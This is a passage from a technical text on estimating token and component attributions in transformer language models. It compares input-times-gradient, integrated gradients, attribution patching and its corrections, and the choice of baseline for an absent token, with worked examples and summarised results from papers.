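Llama and many other recent models use a different arrangement. The model normalizes a copy of each token's vector for use in attention, then adds attention's output to the original vector, forming a running sum called the residual stream (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026, *Layer-wise Target Propagation*). The embedding can therefore reach later layers without passing through the first normalization, so input-times-gradient does not collapse.

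The estimate can still leave out a large part of the effect. Suppose that the bypass contributes 1 to the score in proportion to a, and the route through the first normalization contributes 2:

a + 2a / √(ε + a²)

With ε = 0.00001, the true effect is 3. Input-times-gradient gives 1.00 and integrated gradients with 50 equal steps gives 1.06, because both miss nearly everything that passes through the first normalization. A real model mixes the two routes in later layers. The later normalizations are less abrupt because they act on the embedding plus everything earlier layers have added to it, much as BERT's first normalization acts on the token embedding plus the position embedding.

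### Attribution patching and cancellation

The best measurements of these errors come from research on language model internals. To find which attention heads or neurons produce a behavior, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on one prompt, replace a component's activation with its value on a contrasting prompt, and measure how the score changes. Attribution patching estimates this change by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient. This is the same linear approximation as input-times-gradient with a nonzero baseline, applied to a component's activation instead of a token's embedding.

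Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic study of attribution patching in *AtP*, on models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They used the estimates to decide which components to test first by actually replacing them. The method found the important components with fewer runs than any alternative they tried, but ranked some of them far too low.

Saturated attention caused many of these misses, especially among keys and queries. The fix was to recompute the softmax exactly for each replacement and use the linear estimate only from the attention weights onward. In the example with two keys, this gives the correct drop of 0.4975. Doing this for all keys and queries together takes less compute than two extra forward passes. The fix does not carry over directly to input tokens, because a token's embedding affects attention in every layer and there is no single softmax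 to recompute.

Other misses came from cancellation. A component can affect the score both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. The effects then largely cancel but the errors in estimating them do not, so the total can be badly wrong even when the estimate of each effect is fairly accurate. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9.5, so the true total is 0.5. If the linear estimate makes the indirect effect 5% too large, the estimated total is 10 − 9.975 = 0.025, a twentieth of the true value. If the error is 10%, the estimated total is −0.45, which has the wrong sign.

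Kramár and colleagues checked this explanation on three neurons whose effects attribution patching had greatly underestimated. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total effect, so later layers must have canceled most of it. The third had no direct effect, so only its indirect effects could have canceled one another.

Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results with a small correction. In a 12-layer model where one later layer carries the whole indirect effect of −9.975, GradDrop gives about 0.93, which is nearly twice the true effect of 0.5 but large enough that we would not overlook the component. Taking absolute values discards the sign, and the extra backward passes add compute. GradDrop also helps less when we average over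 many prompts, because the cancellation tends to be specific to a prompt.

The estimate for an input token is at least as prone to cancellation. All of the token's effects on the output start from its one embedding, and input-times-gradient sums thousands of positive and negative coordinate terms.

### Noisy gradients and curvature in later layers

In a deep network, the gradient can vary erratically between nearby inputs, so the slope at one point may be a poor guide to the average slope. Suppose the slope along a token's path averages 1 but fluctuates with a standard deviation of 3. The erasure effect is 1, but a single gradient is typically off by 3. Averaging 50 independent slopes would reduce the typical error to 3/√50 = 0.42. Slopes at neighboring points on a path are not independent, so the real gain is smaller.

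Citing earlier work, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) describe noise as a main weakness of attribution patching in large models in *RelP*, but they do not measure it separately. Without that measurement, it is hard to tell whether an estimate is wrong because of noise or ordinary curvature.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, investigated where the curvature comes from. For a change δ in an activation, they split the error into a remainder and ½ δᵀHδ, where H contains the second derivatives at the original activation. In three model families, the curvature of the score was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Correcting the estimate with the local curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

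In a trained model, the size of the error depends mostly on how all the later layers respond, so calculations for a single softmax or normalization show how the estimate can fail but not how large the error will be.

Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by adding the term ½ δᵀHδ. They can calculate this term without constructing H, using about three times as much compute as a backward pass. They also divide the size of this term by the size of the first estimate to get a reliability score. A score near 1 or above means the estimate may be badly wrong.

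| Example | Linear estimate | With the second-order term | True effect | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" in the film review | 0.106 | 0.412 | 0.863 | 2.9 |
| Attention weight, logit 6 to 0 | 0.015 | 0.059 | 0.498 | 3.0 |
| Normalized vector, scaled to zero | 0.00001 | 0.000025 | 1 | 1.5 |

The score correctly flags all three examples, but the correction does not fix their estimates. On a plateau, the first and second derivatives are both small, so neither reflects the drop further away.

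For such cases, Zhang and Wang divide the change into K steps and apply the correction at each step. If the second derivatives change smoothly, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/K². On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. In the hardest test on smaller models, the method was more accurate than integrated gradients with less than a third of the computation.

### Changing the backward pass

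We can also keep a single backward pass and change the slopes it uses, instead of evaluating the model at more points. Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT replaces the gradient of each nonlinear function with its average slope between the baseline and the input. For the film review, the sigmoid's average slope is 0.863/6 = 0.144, and multiplying it by the token's contribution of 6 gives the exact effect.

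This works for any chain of functions with one input each. When a function has several inputs, the same average slope has to be used for all of them. In the review with both "superb" and "flawless", a baseline without either word gives each word half of their joint effect, as integrated gradients does. The effect of removing either word alone is much smaller.

Layer-wise relevance propagation can use a similar slope. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes its identity rule, which passes the attribution of an activation function g back to its input unchanged. This replaces the derivative of g(z) with g(z)/z, which is the average slope between 0 and z if g(0) = 0. For example, SiLU, z·σ(z), has the value 1.76 at z = 2. The gradient multiplied by the input gives 2.18, while the identity rule gives 1.76, the exact effect of setting z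 to 0.

For a product xy, ordinary gradients credit each factor with the whole product, which matches the effect of removing that factor alone. Propagation rules usually give each factor half, so that the credits add up to xy.

The rule's result can even depend on the order of multiplication, which violates implementation invariance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the three inputs receive 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they receive 12, 6 and 6. Removing any one of the inputs lowers the output by 24, and input-times-gradient gives each input 24.

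Ali and colleagues proposed the simpler change of treating the attention weights and the layer normalization divisor as constants during the backward pass, then computing input-times-gradient as usual. This takes a few small edits to the model's code and no extra computation.

Freezing the divisor prevents the collapse. In the example with the word embedding (2, −2, 0, 0), it raises the estimate from 0.25 to 1.26, the correct value. But it ignores that removing the word shrinks the divisor and so enlarges everything else in the vector. If the score were the third coordinate, removing the word would raise it from 0.63 to 1.41, so the word's true effect would be −0.78. The frozen estimate is 0, and the ordinary gradient gives −0.51.

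Freezing attention discards all of a token's influence on where the model attends. In the attention example, the frozen estimate is 0.998, slightly further from the true value of 1.495 than the ordinary estimate of 1.027. A token that matters only because it directs attention to another token would get no credit from that attention head.

Ali and colleagues tested the two changes separately. They started with a sentence of unknown-word tokens, restored the original words in order of attribution, and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, random order scored 0.664 and ordinary input-times-gradient scored 0.847. Almost all of the improvement on this dataset came from freezing normalization, which alone raised the score to 0.907. Freezing attention alone raised it to 0.855, and freezing both raised it to 0.908.

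AttnLRP, a later set of rules, does propagate attributions through the attention weights. Its softmax rule is a first-order expansion at the current attention logits, so it is equivalent to input-times-gradient for that step. The rule gives the same estimate of 0.015 in the two-key example and therefore does not fix the saturation problem.

You et al. compared AttnLRP with frozen attention on BERT by correlating each method's scores with the effect of masking each token out of attention. On SST, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 with frozen attention. On longer IMDB reviews, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. Freezing attention helped most in the middle and later layers. The study did not test ordinary input-times-gradient.

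Integrated gradients had correlations of −0.05 and 0.00 in the same comparison. Part of the reason may be that You and colleagues rescaled each set of attributions to add up to 1. This reverses every sign when the total is negative, so reviews with negative totals can cancel out the correlations of the others. A low correlation is plausible even without the rescaling, because the whole-input path measures something different from single removals.

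Jantsch and colleagues also freeze most of the network and send a linearized signal back through it, with separate weights for the query, key and value routes. The method requires choosing these weights, and its softmax approximation gives up completeness for a more stable gradient. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B by zeroing the embeddings of either the top-ranked tokens or all the other tokens, and combined the two results into one score. On prompts that ask for a fact, their method scored 28.1, compared with 14.6 for integrated gradients, 8.7 for input-times-gradient and 8.6 for a random ranking.

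### Agreement with actual replacements

Jafari and colleagues' method, RelP, uses the attribution patching formula with a modified gradient. It freezes the divisor in normalization, applies the identity rule to activation functions and, in models with gates, halves the credit for products. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which also uses RelP, stresses that these rules leave the forward pass unchanged. Jafari and colleagues did not freeze attention, so their results mainly test the other changes.

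The comparison used 100 pairs of prompts such as "Then, Tom and Anna went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", where the model should continue with "Anna" and the contrasting prompt swaps the names. The score was the difference between the two names' logits. The table shows how well each estimate correlated with the effect of actual replacement, first for attribution patching and then for RelP. Feed-forward layers are the parts of a transformer that process each token separately.

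| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67, 0.88 | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.55, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73, 0.90 | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.51, 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68, 0.92 | 0.93, 0.97 | 0.72, 0.98 |
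| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |

The linear estimate is often excellent for attention outputs and much worse for the residual stream. One likely reason is that replacing the residual stream changes a large vector that later normalizations rescale. RelP does better in all but one of the 24 comparisons, but its correlations for Qwen2-7B, the largest model, are only between 0.55 and 0.62. Multiplying every estimate by the same positive number does not change the correlation, so even a correlation near 1 does not show that the estimates are the right size.

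The residual stream at the input to the first layer is the embedding, so attribution patching there is input-times-gradient with the other prompt's embedding as the baseline. But the table does not list this layer separately, and moving an embedding to zero may have a different effect from moving it to another name's embedding.

The accuracy of attribution patching can vary greatly between similar models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) studied two models that control robots from images and written instructions. For GR00T N1.7, the estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the measured effects of replacement. For π0.5, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect for changes to direction words, but the measured effect was negative. For other changes to the instructions, its estimates were reasonably accurate in the early layers but increasingly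 too small in the later ones.

The errors are also partly predictable. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2, and that components estimated badly on some prompts tended to be estimated badly on others. Within one prompt, many errors had the same sign, so the paper's method measures a small sample of components exactly and adds the sample's median error to the other estimates. It uses the remaining runs to measure the components with the largest estimates.

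With 256 exact measurements per layer, this reduced the average error on Gemma-2-9B's feed-forward neurons by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. Corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in estimates of a component's average effect over many prompts about facts by 75% to 79% compared with the uncorrected averages.

The larger gain depends on the same component appearing in every prompt, which is not true of the tokens in a new text. The correction within a single prompt uses only that prompt, so it could in principle apply to tokens. This would involve erasing a small sample of tokens, comparing the true effects with the estimates, and shifting the remaining estimates by the median error. Zhang and colleagues tested the correction only on internal components, and it would help with tokens only if the errors in the token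 estimates also tend to share a sign.

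## Choosing the baseline: what counts as an absent token

Both methods compare a token with a baseline that stands in for its absence, so the true effect they estimate depends on the baseline. In the film review, "superb" adds 6 to the logit and the zero vector adds nothing, so replacing the word with the zero vector lowers the score by 0.863. If the mask token's embedding adds 1 to the logit, replacing "superb" with it leaves a logit of −1 and lowers the score by 0.713. The choice of baseline can also change the sign of the effect. A weakly positive word that adds 0.5 to the logit has an effect of +0.5 on the logit relative to the zero vector and −0.5 relative to the mask embedding.

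The ranking of the tokens can change as well. The same baseline vector usually stands in for every token, but each token has its own gradient, so a new baseline shifts the estimates by different amounts. Suppose one token has the embedding (2, 1) and the gradient (1, 0), and another has the embedding (1, 3) and the gradient (0.2, 0.5). With a zero baseline, input-times-gradient gives estimates of 2 and 1.7. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives 1 and 1.5, so the second token now ranks first. Checking for these changes takes more computation with integrated gradients, which needs a new set of gradients for each baseline.

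### What the model receives

The table compares the main ways to remove a token.

| Removal | What the model receives | Did training cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | Nothing from the word, but possibly a position vector | Usually not |
| Padding embedding | The vector for filler at the end of a short text | Only as filler, which attention normally ignores |
| Mask embedding | The vector for a hidden word | Yes, if the model learned to fill in masked words |
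| Average embedding | The mean of the vocabulary's vectors | No |
| Deletion | A shorter text of real tokens | The tokens, but often not the broken sentence |
| Hiding from attention | A text with a position that other tokens cannot read | Mostly at the ends of texts, where padding is |
| Likely words | Several full texts, each with another word in the gap | Mostly |

The zero vector and the padding token's embedding are easy to confuse as baselines because some papers use "zero" to mean the token whose ID is 0, which is the padding token in BERT's tokenizer. That token's embedding is a learned vector and need not consist of zeros.

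Deleting or hiding a token doesn't replace it with a baseline vector, so neither gradient method can estimate the effect directly. If we compare a zero-baseline attribution with the effect of deleting the token, part of the disagreement would remain even if the attribution gave the exact effect of setting the embedding to zero, because zeroing a token and deleting it are different changes to the input.

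### A zeroed token still takes attention

In an attention layer without bias terms, a token's key is a matrix multiplied by its vector. If the vector is zero, the key is zero, and its dot product with any query is zero. The token's attention logit is therefore 0, and the softmax gives it the weight

w = 1 / (1 + Σ_j exp(l_j))

where the l_j are the attention logits of the other tokens. Hiding a token from attention sets its logit to minus infinity instead, which gives it a weight of exactly 0.

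An attention logit of 0 can be high compared with the others. Suppose ten tokens have logits of −2 and an eleventh has a logit of −4. The eleventh receives 1.3% of the attention. If we zero its embedding, its logit rises to 0 and its share to 42%, the largest of any token.

The zeroed token's value vector is also zero, so it adds nothing to the head's output. But the other tokens' weights now sum to only 1 − w, so the output is 1 − w times what it would be if the token were hidden. In this example, zeroing makes the output 42% smaller than hiding does. If the ten logits were 3 instead of −2, the output would be only 0.5% smaller.

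Zeroing a token, unlike deleting it, also leaves a position that takes in information from other tokens. Its query is zero, so all its attention logits are 0 and it receives an equal-weight average of the values of every token it can attend to. From the second layer on, the position holds this average, and later tokens can attend to it.

This calculation fits models like Llama, which have no bias terms in attention and encode position by rotating queries and keys, which leaves a zero vector unchanged. BERT and GPT-2 add a position vector to each embedding and use bias terms, so a word with a zeroed embedding still has a nonzero key that depends on its position, and its attention logit can be high or low.

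### The case for the zero vector

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero embedding for text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so the zero vector is the limiting case of a word with no importance. They concede that the zero embedding is not a valid text input, whereas a black image is a valid input to an image model and looks to a person like the absence of objects.

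The argument seems strongest for embeddings that a network learns for a single task. A pretrained language model also uses its embeddings to predict other words, so a word can have a large embedding even if it is irrelevant to the sentiment of a review. A small norm also does not guarantee a small effect, because a normalization layer can enlarge a short vector.

They also recommend checking that the score at the baseline is near zero. The attributions then add up to roughly the input's score, so we can interpret them without thinking about the baseline. In addition, they want the baseline to carry no signal at all, which a near-zero score does not guarantee. For example, someone could alter a picture of a microscope slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero. If we used this picture as the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect the alteration.

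Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, compared the model output for texts made only of mask tokens with the output for texts made only of padding tokens:

| Tokens in the text | 1 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mask tokens | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| All padding tokens | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

Some of these outputs are above 1, so they cannot be probabilities. The mask token is much closer to neutral in texts of 25 tokens or more, but the two baselines are about equally close in single-token texts. A baseline that passes the check on long reviews may therefore fail it on short ones.

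### Replacing a token with likely words

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) object in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* that replacing a token with a fixed value produces an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the texts in the model's training data. Networks tend to be less confident on such inputs, so an unimportant token can seem to matter. In their example, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 0.890, although the comma has no bearing on whether the review is positive.

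Their alternative, input marginalization, averages the score over words that could fill the gap. For each token, the method works as follows.

1. Put a mask token in the token's place and use BERT to compute the probability p_v of every vocabulary word v in that position.
2. Discard words with a probability below 0.00001, since BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries and each remaining word needs a run of the classifier.
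3. Put each remaining word in the gap and compute the classifier's score, f(v).
4. Average these scores, weighted by p_v and rescaled so that the weights add up to 1.
5. Compare the average with the score of the original text. Kim and colleagues use the difference in log-odds, but the principle is the same for probabilities.

In the example, putting "not" in place of the comma lowers the probability to 0.457. BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002 there, so the substitution lowers the average by about 0.001.

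This method estimates something other than an erasure effect. In terms of the score, it computes

f(x) − Σ_v p_v f(v) = Σ_v p_v (f(x) − f(v))

The original word is usually among BERT's candidate replacements, and it contributes zero to the average effect because replacing a word with itself changes nothing. If BERT gives the original word a probability of 0.95, the average effect on a probability the classifier outputs cannot exceed 0.05, however much the classifier relies on the word. The "Kong" in "Hong Kong" would get almost no credit because "Hong" makes it so easy to guess. This is reasonable if we want to know what information the word adds to its context, but it can mislead us if we want to know which tokens the classifier uses.

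Kim and colleagues tested input marginalization on 700 film-review sentences. They replaced up to a fifth of the tokens, starting with the most important, with words drawn from BERT's predictions, and measured the area under the curve of the predicted probability. A smaller area means that the probability fell faster. The area was 0.497 for input marginalization, 0.517 for erasure with the unknown-word token and 0.528 for erasure with the padding token. But the test favored input marginalization, which uses the same kind of replacement.

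In another comparison, words that human annotators had marked as neutral had an average attribution of 0.053 with input marginalization and 0.175 with padding. This supports the point about commas and other uninformative tokens, although a classifier can rely on a word that people consider neutral.

Input marginalization is also related to the average embedding. If we estimate each replacement with one linear step and average the results, we get

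Σ_v p_v (x_i − e_v) · ∇_i f(x) = (x_i − Σ_v p_v e_v) · ∇_i f(x)

where e_v is the embedding of word v and the p_v add up to 1. This is input-times-gradient with a weighted average of embeddings as the baseline. An average embedding therefore represents a random word from the vocabulary, as long as the score is linear.

For a curved score, input marginalization and replacement with the average embedding can give very different effects. Suppose that the gap left by "superb" is equally likely to hold a word that adds 6 to the logit or one that subtracts 6. The scores with these words are 0.982 and nearly 0, which average 0.491, so input marginalization gives an effect of 0.982 − 0.491 = 0.491. The average of the two embeddings adds nothing to the logit, so replacing "superb" with it lowers the score by 0.863, just as the zero vector does.

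### How unfamiliar inputs distort the measured effect

If we replace a token in a trained model's input and the score drops, the replacement caused the drop, so the result is not obviously wrong even when the new input is out of distribution. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept this in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They object that people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its data, whereas on inputs that the data never covered, the score depends largely on accidents such as the random initial values of the model's parameters.

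They describe a BERT model that learns to classify the sentiment of single words. Erasing a word by replacing it with the mask token always leaves a lone mask token as the input, which never occurred in the sentiment data. Suppose one training run gives the mask token a score of 0.3 and another gives it 0.7. A word that scores 0.5 in both models then has an effect of +0.2 in the first and −0.2 in the second, although both models learned the same thing about the word.

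To compare ways of removing tokens, Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, ten times each on two tasks, classifying the sentiment of film-review sentences and classifying whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI). They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy, assuming it would fall less when the altered inputs were more familiar to the model. Two methods preserved accuracy best, hiding tokens from attention and replacing them with mask tokens. For BERT on film reviews, replacing tokens with zero vectors gave accuracy up to 10.45 points lower than using mask tokens. For RoBERTa, deleting tokens gave accuracy up to 4.72 points lower than hiding them.

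Averaging over likely words often gave accuracy more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though it is meant to keep inputs natural. Accuracy also depends on whether the replacements preserve the original label. A natural replacement can turn a positive review into a negative one, and a classifier that labels the new text correctly is then marked wrong. BERT also has little context for predicting replacements when most of the words are missing, which is why Kim and colleagues stopped at a fifth of the tokens.

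To address this, Hase and colleagues propose training the model on inputs with missing tokens. For each input in a training batch, they added a copy with the same label and 50% to 95% of its tokens removed. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, while accuracy on inputs with missing tokens rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between ways of removing tokens almost disappeared.

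Training models on inputs with tokens removed also changed the measured effects a lot. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, Hase and colleagues tried random sets of tokens and kept those whose removal lowered the model's confidence the most. Removing them lowered confidence by 55.8 points in ordinary models and by 31.6 points in models trained on removals. This suggests that much of the effect in ordinary models came from unfamiliar gaps. However, the second number comes from different models, so we cannot use it to correct the effects measured in an existing model.

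### Points between two embeddings

Integrated gradients also evaluates the model at points between the baseline and the input, and these points generally don't match the embedding of any token. Token embeddings are a finite set of points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a line between two of them will almost never pass through a third.

Points in the middle of the path can be far from any embedding the model has read. If all embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the point halfway between two of them is 0.71 from each of the two and 1.22 from every other embedding. Real embeddings are not so regular.

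If the model behaves strangely between word embeddings, the effect on the attributions depends on the path. When only one token moves from the baseline to its real embedding, the integral equals the difference between the scores at the two ends, so the model's behavior in between has no effect. When all the tokens move together, the total still depends only on the scores at the ends, but the gradients along the path determine how that total is divided among the tokens, so strange behavior there can change the individual attributions.

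### Discretized Integrated Gradients

Sanyal and Ren designed Discretized Integrated Gradients (DIG) to keep the intermediate points close to real words. They use the padding embedding as the baseline and build a path of m points for each word.

1. For every word in the vocabulary, list its nearest neighbors in the embedding space.
2. Starting from the input word, choose one of its neighbors as an anchor.
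3. Check each coordinate of the anchor. If it lies between the word's coordinate and the baseline's, keep it. If not, replace it with the word's coordinate moved a fraction 1/m of the way to the baseline's.
4. Use the adjusted anchor as the next point on the path.
5. Look for the next anchor among the neighbors of the current one, and repeat until the path has enough points. The path ends at the baseline.
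6. Multiply the gradient at each point by the step to the next point, coordinate by coordinate, and add up the results.

For example, let the word be (4, 2, −2), the baseline (0, 0, 0), m = 4 and the anchor (3, 2.5, −1). The anchor's first and third coordinates lie between those of the word and the baseline, so they stay the same. The second coordinate, 2.5, lies outside that range, so 2 − ¼ × 2 = 1.5 replaces it, and the next point on the path is (3, 1.5, −1).

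Sanyal and Ren tried two ways to choose the anchor. The first, a greedy version, takes the neighbor that needs the smallest adjustment, and the second takes the neighbor with the most coordinates already in range. Either way, the adjusted point is usually no longer a word. In the BERT model for film-review sentences, the average distance to the nearest word was 0.302 for ordinary integrated gradients, 0.249 for the greedy version and 0.173 for the second.

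"Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models" tested the word rankings from its method, DIG, and from integrated gradients by replacing the top 20% of words with padding and measuring the change in the log-probability of the predicted class. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the average change on film-review sentences was −1.259 with DIG and −0.950 with integrated gradients, which corresponds to multiplying the probability by about 0.28 and 0.39. The paper reports that DIG did better in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The test removes many words at once, so it does not show whether any single attribution matches the effect of removing that word.

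It is also unclear whether closeness to real words caused the improvement. Sanyal and Ren tried choosing anchors at random from the whole vocabulary. On IMDB reviews, integrated gradients scored −0.446, random anchors −0.834, and the best version of DIG −0.878, so random anchors achieved about 90% of the improvement. Across the nine combinations, the correlation between distance to real words and test result averaged 0.32 and ranged from −0.68 to 1.00.

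Completeness holds in theory, as it does for any smooth path, but in practice DIG's steps are long and irregular, which leaves a gap between the summed attributions and the change in output. Increasing m narrows this gap for integrated gradients by adding points to the same path. For DIG it changes the path, and Sanyal and Ren found that it widened the gap. Three rounds of inserting the midpoint between each pair of neighboring points lowered the gap from 4.9% to 1.9%, but the ranking's test result worsened slightly, from −1.259 to −1.181. This suggests that part of DIG's advantage came from the coarse sum.

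### The uniform variant

Sinha Roy and Kundu point out that DIG does not ensure that its points are evenly spaced between the word and the baseline, or close to either. Their variant, Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients (UDIG), places equally spaced points on the straight line between the two, looks for real words near each point, and chooses an anchor by either of Sanyal and Ren's rules. It then adjusts the anchor's coordinates as DIG does, multiplies each gradient by its step, and adds up the results. UDIG also replaces the padding baseline with the mask embedding.

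The table gives their results for three sets of film reviews. The first three columns of numbers show the change in log-probability after removing the top 20% of words, where lower is better. The last two show the median gaps in the total.

| Model and data | Integrated gradients | DIG | UDIG | DIG gap | UDIG gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | −0.950 | −1.229 | −1.653 | 33% | 25% |
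| DistilBERT, IMDB | −0.569 | −0.566 | −0.966 | 30% | 20% |
| DistilBERT, Rotten Tomatoes | −0.424 | −0.482 | −0.531 | 35% | 31% |
| BERT, SST-2 | −0.670 | −0.835 | −1.024 | 44% | 26% |
| BERT, IMDB | −0.598 | −0.739 | −1.082 | 110% | 15% |
| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | −0.935 | −0.912 | −1.073 | 72% | 26% |

UDIG ranks best in every row, but it changes both the path and the baseline. The SST-2 results for integrated gradients are the same as Sanyal and Ren's, which used padding as the baseline. Without results for integrated gradients with the mask baseline, we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the path. DIG's advantage looks less reliable here than in the original paper, since DIG is no better than integrated gradients in two of the six rows.

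The gaps are large for both methods. For DistilBERT on SST-2 with one round of midpoints, Sanyal and Ren reported a gap of 3.7% for DIG, while Sinha Roy and Kundu found 33%. Perhaps the two papers calculate the percentage differently. UDIG's gaps are smaller but still between 15% and 31%, so its attributions don't account for a sizable part of the change in score. UDIG also divides the attributions by their norm at the end, so they would not add up to the change even if the integral were exact.

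These scores date from 2021 and 2024 and were measured on small classifiers, so they are weak evidence of how either method would perform on a current language model. UDIG's preferred baseline also requires a mask token, which GPT-style models do not have. For these models, Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest the zero vector or the padding embedding.

### Models trained on masks

We can also train a language model from the start to handle absent tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) does this with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter masked diffusion model from Guide Labs. The model learns by reconstructing texts in which mask tokens replace a random share of the original tokens, and it generates text by filling in a block of mask tokens. Earlier work used masks similarly when fine-tuning classifiers.

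Madsen and colleagues define a token's input attribution as the output's logit with the token present minus its logit with a baseline in the token's place. They consider this meaningful only if the model was trained on inputs containing the baseline. For Steerling-8B, the baseline is the mask embedding, which the model learns to treat as a position with no information. When they later trained the model to follow instructions, they masked anywhere from none to all of the tokens throughout the conversation, including the user's prompt, so that the model would keep training on masked prompts.

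This largely answers the objection to the endpoint. If we replace one prompt token with a mask, the model receives a kind of input that was common in its training, and the change in the logit reflects what it learned to do without that token.

Madsen and colleagues compute attributions for Steerling-8B with integrated gradients, along a straight line from the mask embedding to the token's embedding. Only the two ends of this line occur in training, although they describe the whole line as "a path of states the model was trained on". Each position in training holds either a token or a mask token, never a blend of the two. The points in between are therefore as far outside Steerling-8B's training as token embeddings scaled by half are outside any other model's.

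The formula describes the path of one token and does not specify whether the others move with it. If only that token moves, the total equals the effect of masking it, so unfamiliar points along the path do no harm as long as the sum is accurate. If all tokens move together, each gets a share of the joint effect, which can differ from the effect of masking that token alone even when the model behaves well along the whole path.

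Madsen and colleagues also require a faithful attribution to predict the result of an intervention within a set tolerance. The four interpretability metrics they report for Steerling-8B all concern its internal concepts, such as how much of a prediction passes through them. None compares input attributions with the effect of masking a token. That comparison would be simple, because masking one token at a time gives exactly the quantity in their definition without evaluating the model between two embeddings.

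## How well the estimates predict actual removals

The most direct way to test an attribution is to remove one token at a time and compare each change in the score with its estimate. Most of the experiments below instead remove the highest-ranked tokens together and record how far the score falls. This measures the tokens' joint effect and uses only the order of the attributions, so multiplying them all by 100 would not change the result.

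Two common measures are comprehensiveness, the drop in the score when we remove the top-ranked tokens, and sufficiency, the drop when we remove all the other tokens. Both are joint erasure effects. A good ranking gives a large drop in the first case and a small drop in the second.

### Erasing the top-ranked words

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on an LSTM classifier (a network that reads a text one word at a time), an LSTM with an attention layer, and BERT. They used SST-2 film-review sentences (19 words on average), Yelp reviews (20 words) and AG News articles (41 words). For each result, they drew 300 test texts at random, ranked the words, set the embeddings of the top-ranked words to zero and measured the change in the probability of the predicted class. They ran integrated gradients with 20 steps.

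Integrated gradients generally found sets of words with a larger joint effect than input-times-gradient did. More steps improved its results further, and by more for BERT than for the LSTM. Liu and colleagues conclude that BERT's output changes less smoothly along the integration path than the LSTM's, which is consistent with the abrupt changes that layer normalization can cause.

However, their derivation and their experiment use different paths. The derivation moves only the erased words to zero, so those words must be known in advance. The experiment uses the attributions to choose which words to erase, so its path runs from the full text to a baseline where all embeddings are zero. With more steps, the attributions on this path approach shares of the effect of erasing the whole text. The improvement with more steps shows that these shares gave a good order for removing words from these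 texts, but not that the estimates came closer to the words' own erasure effects.

### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues designed a test that uses the signs and relative sizes of the attributions as well as their order. A method satisfies *Sensitivity-n* if, for every set of n features, their attributions add up to the change in score when we remove the whole set. Sensitivity-1 therefore requires each feature's attribution to equal the effect of erasing that feature. For an input with N features, Sensitivity-N is the same as completeness.

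None of the methods they studied can satisfy this for every n unless the model behaves linearly, so they measured how close each one comes. For a given input and n, they drew 100 random sets of n features and calculated the correlation between the summed attributions and the measured changes in score. They then averaged this correlation over a thousand inputs.

The best method can depend entirely on n. Suppose that three tokens have the score

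0.8 · min(1, x + y) + 0.1z

and that all three equal 1, with a baseline of zero. Either x or y is enough for the first term, so the two are redundant. Input-times-gradient gives the same values as single erasures here.

| Tokens removed | True effect | Sum of single erasure effects | Sum of integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| y | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| z | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| x and y | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
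| x and z | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| y and z | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

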